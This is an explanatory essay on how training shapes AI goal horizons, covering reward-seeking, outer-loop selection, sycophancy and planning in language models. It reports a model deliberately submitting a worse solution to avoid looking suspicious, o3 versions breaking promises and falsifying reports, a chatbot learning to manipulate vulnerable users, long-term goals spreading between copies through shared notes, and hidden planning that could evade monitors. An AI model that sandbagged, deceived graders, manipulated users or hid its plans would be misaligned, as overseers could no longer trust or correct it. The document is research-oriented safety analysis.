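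Redwood Research hopes that the first kind would be less likely to attempt a takeover, because a single action can do little. But it has little confidence in this protection, because the AI might find ways to cooperate across separate actions.

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single transcript. If an agent does a piece of work and gets a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes, the report belongs to a different episode from the work. Several transcripts that jointly earn one reward make up a single episode. The risk depends on how long the agent thinks its episode is. An agent that expects its reward after one small task has little time to disempower anyone, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode has much longer. Developers can encourage agents to think in short episodes by dividing a large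 project into small tasks, though the agents will then probably work together less well.

Longer episodes might also make a model more likely to learn goals that reach beyond them. Carlsmith thinks the chance rises at least somewhat, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and predicts them better. He describes part of this view as a hazy intuition that he can't justify. Month-long episodes don't give a model any more direct reason to care about distant galaxies than five-minute ones do.

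Developers can't run many episodes of a very long task, such as maximising a company's profit over a year, so they may instead reward the AI for steps that look profitable. If this works, the AI will want long-term profit itself, and its developers will have deliberately created a goal that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith warns that judging steps this way will be less precise than measuring real outcomes. Developers might be able to tell that a strategy will make money but not that it will harm other people, and training would then fail to distinguish an AI that cares about the harm from one that doesn't.

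The third kind of fitness-seeker, the *deployment influence-seeker*, wants the AI to keep using its present way of thinking in deployment. Suppose trainers offer an AI the maximum score for a trick that will get it replaced tomorrow. An AI that believes the offer and wants only today's reward performs the trick, but an influence-seeker refuses. Redwood Research expects an influence-seeker to care about the future only about as far ahead as the process that selects it runs, perhaps to the end of deployment, but not for decades.

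Developers might produce agents with longer-term goals by trying to remove misaligned short-term goals. An agent that cares only about the current reward will often misbehave where people can see it. If developers keep training against the misbehaviour they notice, the agents that remain may be those that care about what happens after developers notice.

### The reward-seeking measurements of 2026

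In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which provides evidence on what some trained models pursue. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. They call this dependence reward-seeking.

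A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is to score highly behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. Telling a model about the grader in a prompt can fail, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one case, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

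The researchers instead trained models further on invented documents, including news articles, academic papers and company memos, written as though certain facts were true. In one set, the grader prefers programs that build lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers explicit loops. They trained a second copy of the same model on documents with the preferences swapped. About 4,600 documents covered each party's preference, and none was meant to show an AI acting on it.

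The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

Scores could range from 100 percentage points, for a model that always followed the grader, to −100, for one that always followed the leadership. The documents had to set two parties against each other because models attributed one party's preferences to another. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, and inferred that the leadership must agree with the law.

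The main experiment compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law) on three questions of programming style. It used four successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. The experiment required 36 further-trained copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style questions and two directions.

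On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions favoured the grader over every other party more strongly than the earliest did. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every party's wishes. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely. They concluded that the result was not adequately explained by later versions having absorbed the documents better.

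A second experiment replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

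In each case, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar gap appeared when the model chose whether to falsify regulatory reports.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. One shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. According to *Measuring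 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, the second model's smaller shift fits Redwood Research's view that this model had absorbed reward hacking less deeply.

The results suggest that reinforcement learning made these versions of o3 care more about what earns a high score. This is consistent with training having given them goals limited to the current task, but the measurements don't show that their goals are limited in this way. A model that wants reward on this episode would follow the grader, and so would one that pleases graders to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish the two.

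Evidence from newer models is ambiguous in the same way. In one reported case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained answers it was not supposed to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have been trying to avoid losing credit for that task, or to avoid what people would do to it afterwards.

An experiment to test whether a model's goals extend beyond the episode would have to change the model's beliefs about what its scores affect. Experimenters could give it documents stating that a certain grader's scores never affect later training or deployment. A model that values the score itself would still try to please that grader, while one that wanted scores only to protect a later goal would have less reason to.

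The versions of o3 in this study also had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tests they used. A released model may have other goals besides any goal of scoring highly, and those may extend over a different period.

### Memory, further training and reflection

A goal that is limited to the episode at the end of training may extend beyond the episode once the AI is deployed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns against assuming that an AI's motives stay the same throughout deployment. Its argument is openly speculative and concerns many copies of a model that work at the same time and can leave information for one another.

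Long-term goals could spread among copies of an AI agent even if they rarely arise, because a single copy that develops an ambitious long-term goal can promote it in memory files, messages or shared code that other copies read. A copy might develop such a goal by chance, because someone gives it a very ambitious task, or because it hides a mistake and then has to keep hiding it. A copy that cares only about its current score has little reason to influence later copies, but one with a long-term goal has a strong reason to give them the same goal.

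This asymmetry has limits. Redwood Research acknowledges that near-term motives may also shape what later copies want, since changes in motives have near-term effects. A copy that reads another's notes may treat them as information about the task and keep its own goal. Redwood's example, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, suggests that a trait can spread through text that copies of a model read, but the trait was a persona and had nothing to do with how far ahead Grok's goals reached.

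Developers may also keep training a model while people are using it. The maximum length of the incentivised episode then grows with every day of training, because an adjustment in the second year can depend on what the model did in the first. Whether the episode reaches that length depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. Training that still scores each day separately could even counteract drift in the model's goals if that drift lowers its reward. But if developers reward a collector's notes for how useful they are a week later, the sessions share a reward and so form one episode by Redwood Research's definition.

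Reflection could make an agent's goals longer-term without any further training. An agent that has learned to seek reward may be deployed where nobody scores it. It might then behave as though it were still in training, fall back on its other motives, or try to work out what it really wants. If its motives include even a slight long-term goal, Redwood Research thinks that goal is fairly likely to prevail, because an agent that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire. Success could also change an influence-seeker. Once it is securely deployed, it has little more to gain in the near term, so a weak concern for the distant future could start to determine what it does.

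Carlsmith considers a similar change during training, when a model may have only an unorganised mix of habits and impulses that favour getting coins. On reflection, it might decide that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time, much as some people adopt very long-term goals after studying ethics. He is reluctant to rely on this comparison because some people show little inclination to organise their values in this way and still do difficult work, and people who do reflect often choose short-term goals. If most of a model's impulses concern the current episode, reflection may well leave it with a goal that also concerns only that episode.

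A strictly value-myopic stamp collector cares only about how many stamps it has at tonight's count. It has no reason to become far-sighted before then, because a far-sighted collector would give up some of today's stamps for tomorrow's. But it also doesn't care what it will want tomorrow, so it has no reason to make sure it stays short-sighted after the count.

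## Selection across episodes by outer training loops

An outer loop that keeps the stamp collectors with the best annual totals will tend to keep any that happen to write to dealers, even though the inner loop, which trains them daily, gives them no credit for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether an outer loop can make agents give up reward now for reward later when the inner loop has a discount factor of 0.

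### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In their test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on what it did the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. With γ at 0, only the current round's reward counts in training, so each round is effectively a separate episode and defecting is always better. The designers want the agent to defect, because this shows that it is ignoring the next round.

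The test works because its rounds, unlike textbook episodes, are not independent. Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. They call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to cooperate.

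The agent in this test is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It does not represent the next round, so it cannot plan for it. If it ends up cooperating, the training process has favoured far-sighted behaviour, but that doesn't show that the agent values the future.

### Which algorithms stayed myopic

Krueger and colleagues found that plain gradient learning passed their test. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that strengthens actions according to the reward that follows them, almost never led to cooperation when γ was 0.

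They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At the end of each interval, it ranks the learners by their reward in the last round, copies the best fifth over the worst fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations, of up to 1,000 learners, often ended up cooperating more than they defected. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also produced more cooperation because the outer loop intervened more often.

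Selection over several rounds can favour cooperation, but population-based training also favoured it when the selection interval was a single round. It did so because an agent's current policy predicts its previous move well. An agent that consistently cooperates earns 0 each round and one that consistently defects earns −1/2, so even a one-round comparison favours the cooperator.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 that round, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the original defector earns −1/2, because it also defected the round before, while the new one earns 1/2. If we continue the example by the same rules, both would earn −1/2 in the round after that, and the outer loop would soon replace them with cooperators, which still earn 0.

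Two further experiments distinguished between the explanations. One used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer interval causes cooperation.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which here averages the reward that has followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. That can bring the two averages closer together and keep the agent cooperating.

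In 10 of 30 runs the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and this behaviour persisted in much longer runs. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and losing 1/2, and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. So a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour even without an outer loop, but the failure looks fragile.

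A second test used prediction instead of reward. A learner had to forecast two random quantities that both averaged 0, and a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to forecast next time. Such a forecast is related to a self-fulfilling prediction because it influences what the learner later has to predict. Plain gradient learning again kept to the forecast of 0, while population-based training with many learners often did not.

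### Recommendations, and a remedy that worked only in the simple tests

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. It could raise that score by learning what users wanted, or by changing users' interests and driving some users away until the remaining audience was easy to predict.

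The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. With it, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and the users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Because more accurate recommenders might change their users more however they were trained, the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, population-based training was associated with more change, but at low accuracy with less. The simulation was built so that users would drift in any case, so it can show that an outer loop increases the drift, but not how large the effect would be on a real service.

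The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. Swapping reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the level of plain gradient learning. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time.

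In the news simulation, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift when there was an outer loop, and it mostly made learning harder when there wasn't one. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the audience come to differ, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Swapping works only if the environments are interchangeable, and they won't stay interchangeable for long if learners can change them substantially.

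### Trying the test on language models

A 2023 proposal described how to give the same test to language models but reported no results. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so researchers need a way to give a finished model its goal. If they explain the goal in a prompt and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. They could instead train the model further on the game with γ at 0, and cooperation would then be more worrying. But a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

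*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes a related experiment, which trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas between copies of itself. The other player is a present copy instead of a past self, so the experiment doesn't directly test concern for the future. But it shows why gradient training and selection between whole models can have opposite effects.

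The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each by its average score against the other 15. Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. If k of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperator averages (2k − 17)/15 and a defector averages 2k/15, so the defector is ahead by 17/15 for any k. Training reinforces answers that beat their group's average, so it favours defection in mixed groups. But a group of all cooperators averages 1 and a group of all defectors averages 0, so an outer loop that compared whole groups would favour the cooperative one.

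Training changed Kimi's stated views as expected. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of itself, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. A reader's comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* predicts that policy-gradient training will teach reward-seeking agents to defect, while selection between whole policies might produce some collusion.

### How strongly do developers select?

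Developers often select across episodes unintentionally. They try several learning rates and keep the best run, save a model at many points in training and release one of them, or compare two versions of a product by how many users come back. Any of these can favour far-sighted behaviour if the score covers many episodes and what the model does in one affects its score in another. Comparing chatbots by return visits meets both conditions, because what happens in one conversation affects whether there is another, while picking the version that solves the most separate maths problems meets neither in a meaningful way.

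Even a formal outer loop may optimize only over a short horizon. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most meta-learning methods for long tasks use an outer objective that covers only one or a few inner updates. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) calls evolution strategies, a popular method of this kind, "greedy" and reports experiments in which they failed to select for long-term benefits. The outer loop's horizon is thus a design choice, much like the discount factor γ.

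Newer outer loops adjust the software around a language model, called its harness, instead of the model itself. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an inner loop that repeatedly changes an agent's harness for one task. An outer loop revises how the inner loop makes these changes, so that agents improve faster across many tasks. The outer loop might favour a change that lowers performance at first but raises it a few rounds later. There is less reason to expect it to favour sacrificing one task for another, unless the tasks share something that an agent can change.

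One way to compare these pressures is by how much information each supplies. Keeping the best of 100 saved models supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a yes-or-no decision to launch supplies at most one bit. Population-based training can apply much more pressure because it selects repeatedly. If a learner and all its copies stay in the top fifth of a population of 1,000, their number roughly doubles each interval, and they make up nearly half the population after nine intervals. Gradient descent is stronger still, since it adjusts all of a model's parameters at every step in a direction calculated to raise reward.

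Gradient descent will therefore usually override a developer's occasional choices when the two conflict. Population-based training did override it in Krueger and colleagues' test, but the agent had only one parameter, and the outer loop worked best when it was large and frequent. The two may not conflict, however, if a long-term goal and a short-term one earn the same reward in training. The gradient then doesn't favor either goal, and a few bits of selection could determine which one survives. This requires that some candidates have the long-term goal and others the short-term one, and that the difference affects what developers measure.

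Developers also choose the reward signals. That choice may supply only one bit of information, but it sets the direction of every later gradient step, so choosing a training signal can change a model far more than choosing among finished models.

### The GPT-4o update and the harm in short-term feedback

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

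OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

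A longer horizon isn't needed to explain this behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced similar behaviour by repeatedly training a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their therapy conversations ended after one reply, so the model had no later turn to prepare for. It still learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user would reward it. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and behave properly with everyone else.

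Williams and colleagues attribute the harmful behaviour partly to users' myopia, since people may approve of a reply before its harm becomes apparent. They also found that common remedies were unreliable. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were unrealistic in places, but the results, together with OpenAI's experience, make a good case that myopic training can itself be harmful.

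Measuring success over a longer horizon doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that one version of the update won its A/B tests because users returned more often. Daily and weekly return rates had reportedly become the company's main measures of success, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. If that is right, a measure that extended beyond a single conversation favoured the same flattery as the thumbs-up did. OpenAI's own account is compatible with the report, since it lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but it doesn't say that return rates determined the choice.

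OpenAI didn't specify how long-term satisfaction would enter its process, and the effect on the model's horizon depends on that. If the company used it only to approve or block launches, it would be a weak outer loop. If the company rewarded each reply according to how satisfied the user was a month later, the incentivised episode would become a month long. Training would then reinforce whatever made users easier to satisfy later, including changing what they want, as the simulated recommender did to improve its score. The company could also train on non-myopic approval of each reply. This would keep the training myopic, but a flattering reply can mislead the judge as well as the user.

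Context swapping would be hard to combine with a long-term measure of this kind. To learn whether a version of a chatbot leaves people satisfied after a month, a company has to let them keep using that version, so each version benefits from whatever it has done to its users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. A return visit can also be a sign of dependence, and waiting longer to count the visits doesn't distinguish usefulness from dependence.

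## Language models trained to predict the next token

Before training a chatbot on ratings, a company *pretrains* a neural network on a huge collection of existing text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

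People have often called models trained this way myopic because each prediction covers a single token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that pretraining encourages only one of the three kinds of myopia, consequence-blindness. The training text already exists, so the model has no reason to choose words for their effects. But pretraining does reward the model for thinking ahead, and it shapes the model's work on one token partly to help predict later ones.

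### Thinking ahead to predict one word

A model often can't predict the next word well without guessing what comes after it. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave sentences like this to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always predicted "a", the more common word. The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

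To find out how, Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into components, each of which tends to respond to one concept. They found components for the planned noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the model had written the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", raising them to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had such components too, but few were active when those models failed.

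A predictor whose only goal is to predict the next token would still consider later tokens, because guessing that "accountant" is coming improves its forecast of "an". Pretraining therefore works against cognitive myopia even where it doesn't give a model any goals about later tokens.

### Preparing for later tokens

Most language models are transformers. A transformer computes intermediate results at each token, and attention lets it reuse them at later tokens. During training, the gradient of the loss at the twentieth token flows back through these connections to the computation at the fifth. Training therefore adjusts the computation at the fifth token to improve the predictions at every later token that uses its results.

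*How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites evidence that models look up facts about a noun as soon as it appears. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts retrieving the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is" and the location matters only if the text later mentions it. The essay concludes that a model will trade some accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones, so pretraining is not value-myopic.

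What the model gives up is effort. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The forecasts that minimise the loss on a whole passage also minimise it on each token. A model with unlimited capacity would face no trade-off between tokens. A real model can do only a limited amount of computation at each token, and it may use some of that to prepare for later tokens, which makes its current forecast less accurate. But it never lowers its loss by giving a probability that it has already worked out to be wrong.

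In a comment on the essay, Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the difference with a model that is given a number x and must predict the xth Fibonacci number, then the next one. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, as in 34, 55, 89.) A shared component processes x and passes its result to two output components, one for each prediction. The second output component also sees the first Fibonacci number, but the component is too small to work out the next number by itself.

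Both losses train the shared component. If its capacity is limited, it will trade some accuracy on the first number for accuracy on the second, as a transformer does through attention.

The first output component could also help the second by encoding information in the final digits of its answer. When x is 10, it could output 55.0000000000034, and the second component could add the 34 to 55 to get 89. Training won't produce this behavior, because it gives the second component the true first number from the data instead of the first component's answer. The extra digits would never reach the second component, and they would slightly increase the first component's error. Oesterheld adds that even if the answer were passed on, the first component would not learn to do this, because only its own loss adjusts it.

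During pretraining, a language model's predictions don't change the text it has to predict next. In *Steering Behaviour*, Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment (2022) imagine training text that contains the word "this" 10,000 times. In one of those places, the word is followed by a string of odd symbols and then a very long run of the letter a. A model that had to predict its own output could produce the symbols after every "this", because the run of a's that follows is easy to predict. In pretraining, the model is scored against the original text, so predicting the symbols too often only raises its loss.

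### What it costs to block the gradient

Engineers can remove the incentive to prepare for later tokens by putting stop gradients in the attention layers. The model can still use earlier results at later tokens, but the losses at later tokens no longer adjust how it computes those results. Hubinger used the stop gradient only as an analogy, but here it is an actual change to the training code.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes an informal experiment of this kind at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Researchers trained four ordinary transformers and four with blocked gradients on the same data, at sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. Blocking the gradients did little harm at the smallest size but more harm as the models grew. The essay gives no figures and cautions against treating the result as strong evidence.

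Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) ran a similar experiment and published the numbers in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They wanted to know why the results a model computes at one token are useful at later ones. One possibility, "pre-caching", is that the model computes things it doesn't need yet because they will help later. The other, "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps to predict the present token also happens to help later. Training with blocked gradients never teaches a model to pre-cache, though the model can still leave breadcrumbs. The difference in loss between models trained with and without blocked gradients therefore measures how much pre-caching matters.

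The first experiment used an artificial task that requires a network to compute results before it needs them. At each step the network receives a random number and usually has to repeat it. Occasionally it must instead apply a rapidly varying function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which is too much for a small network to do all at once. The ordinary network learned to apply the function to each number on arrival and store the result, even when only 1% of steps required the sum and about 90% of the stored results were never needed. The network with blocked gradients did little better than one that always output 0.

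On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the blocked version 3.40. A version that could see only the current token reached 5.33, so blocking the gradient lost only about 6% of the benefit of context. The blocked model was better at the start of a passage, when it could devote all its capacity to the next token, but fell behind as the passage went on.

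Another network used the ordinary model's stored results but was trained to predict only the next token, and its loss was 3.26. This gives an estimate that preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 per token.

The benefit of pre-caching grew with model size. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the performance gap between ordinary and blocked training widened steadily. These runs began from models that had already been through ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn what they learned there. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation. But the result agrees with the informal one from Conjecture. Wu and colleagues suggest that models trained with blocked gradients may be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute serves the next token.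 If the trend continues, developers would have to give up more performance for that benefit as models get bigger.

### Planned rhymes

Writing a rhyming couplet takes planning further ahead than choosing between "a" and "an". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those components, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also insert a plan for a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model would end the line with it.

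This evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's activity differs between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. Most models then finished the couplet with the new rhyme about as often as they normally used the original one.

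Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. The signs of planning were stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test and found much less planning. They require a plan both to cause the final word and to shape the preceding words so that they lead up to it. They could change the rhyme in about 40% of couplets from the largest Qwen-3 model, which rhymed about 60% of the time without intervention. But the words the model wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. These models mostly began the second line without much of a plan and, near its end,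 looked back for the rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that an observer can easily overestimate planning, because a model can carry information about a coming rhyme without relying on it. The study tested models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the ending up to 63% of the time in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in the other models, which drew on the first line's rhyming word directly when producing the ending.

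These experiments show that some models plan a line of verse, about eight tokens, without writing the plan down, but not how far ahead stronger models can plan. Hanna and Ameisen connect the question to scheming, because a model that plans this way could pursue a secret goal without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning. They saw little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3. Planning a rhyme is a failure of cognitive myopia only, and it doesn't suggest that the model cares about anything after the poem.

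### Predictions that make themselves true

Consequence-blindness matters for predictors because a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company has a machine that predicts anything its users ask about, and an employee worries that it will learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

Suppose the machine forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and the bank's customers read the forecast. If the forecast is p, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 40% is accurate, because it leads to a run 40% of the time. If the trainers penalise the machine by the square of its error, this forecast has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. A forecast of 0% leads to a run 20% of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.2. Calm customers are easier to predict, so a machine that takes its own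 influence into account will forecast 0%, even though the true probability is then 20%.

The squared penalty is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest forecasts score best if they can't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues proved that when forecasts can affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is generally not accurate. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, they designed rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. They also proved that no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes, so choosing a better score is not a general solution.

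Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, which he and Xavier O'Rorke described in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), instead prevents the answers that are scored from influencing events. After the oracle answers a question, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. The trainers score the answer against what happens only in those cases. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed score. It therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

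This protects people from manipulation but makes some forecasts less useful. If hearing no forecast affects the bank's customers in the same way as a forecast of 0%, the oracle will answer 20%, which would be correct if nobody had consulted it. Once the customers have read that answer, the true probability is 30%.

Pretraining gets a similar result without a random device, since someone wrote the next token before the model predicted it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this comparison and notes that a model trained this way will be miscalibrated when its output has effects. The essay considers this tradeoff worthwhile because it probably makes the model easier to align. It also likens the model to an agent that follows lonely causal decision theory. Such an agent treats every other decision, including its own later ones, as unaffected by what it does now.

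### When models write the training text

The argument for consequence-blindness assumes that the training text does not depend on what the model does, but language models now write a growing share of that text. One reader of the essay saw no problem with this, because the model that wrote the text is not the model learning from it. That is partly right, since an older model's saved output is as fixed as text written by a person, and training does not reward a newer model for influencing it.

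However, the easiest way for the newer model to predict a system much like itself may be to use its own inclinations. Suppose it has to predict whether a copy of itself will call heads or tails. Either prediction is correct if both models lean towards it. Accuracy alone no longer determines what the model should predict, just as it can fail to determine which of several self-fulfilling forecasts a machine should make.

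The dependence becomes causal when developers keep updating a model on text from its own conversations, because what the model writes today can then affect what it has to predict next week. Another reader became more worried about this after cheap fine-tuning methods made frequent updates practical. Ordinary gradient training still doesn't account for that effect within each update, but selection between versions may, as Krueger and colleagues found in their forecasting test.

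*How LLMs are and are not myopic* discusses two remedies and explains why each might fail. Developers could keep model-written text out of the training data, but a model trained only on human writing might still detect that the text it is generating has drifted from anything a human would write. They could instead add more model-written text to teach a model how models should behave, but the model might infer that it differs from those it has read about. Several readers doubted that models detect such things without prompting and asked for a reproducible demonstration. Another reader said he had seen it happen in a large model whose outputs he was not allowed to share.

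### Far-sighted characters

Like the imitator of the expert stamp collector, a pretrained model can continue someone else's long-term plan. Suppose it continues the diary of a dealer who intends to corner the market in penny reds over ten years. The most likely next entry describes the next step of the scheme, such as a loan, a quiet purchase or a false rumour about forgeries. If someone connects the model to an email account and also has it write the dealer's letters, the model will send out the rumour.

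*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes this as seeking power for the simulated character and not for the simulator. Other dealers lose money either way, but the scheme doesn't carry over if someone asks the same model to continue a recipe, because the dealer's plan exists only in the text that describes him.

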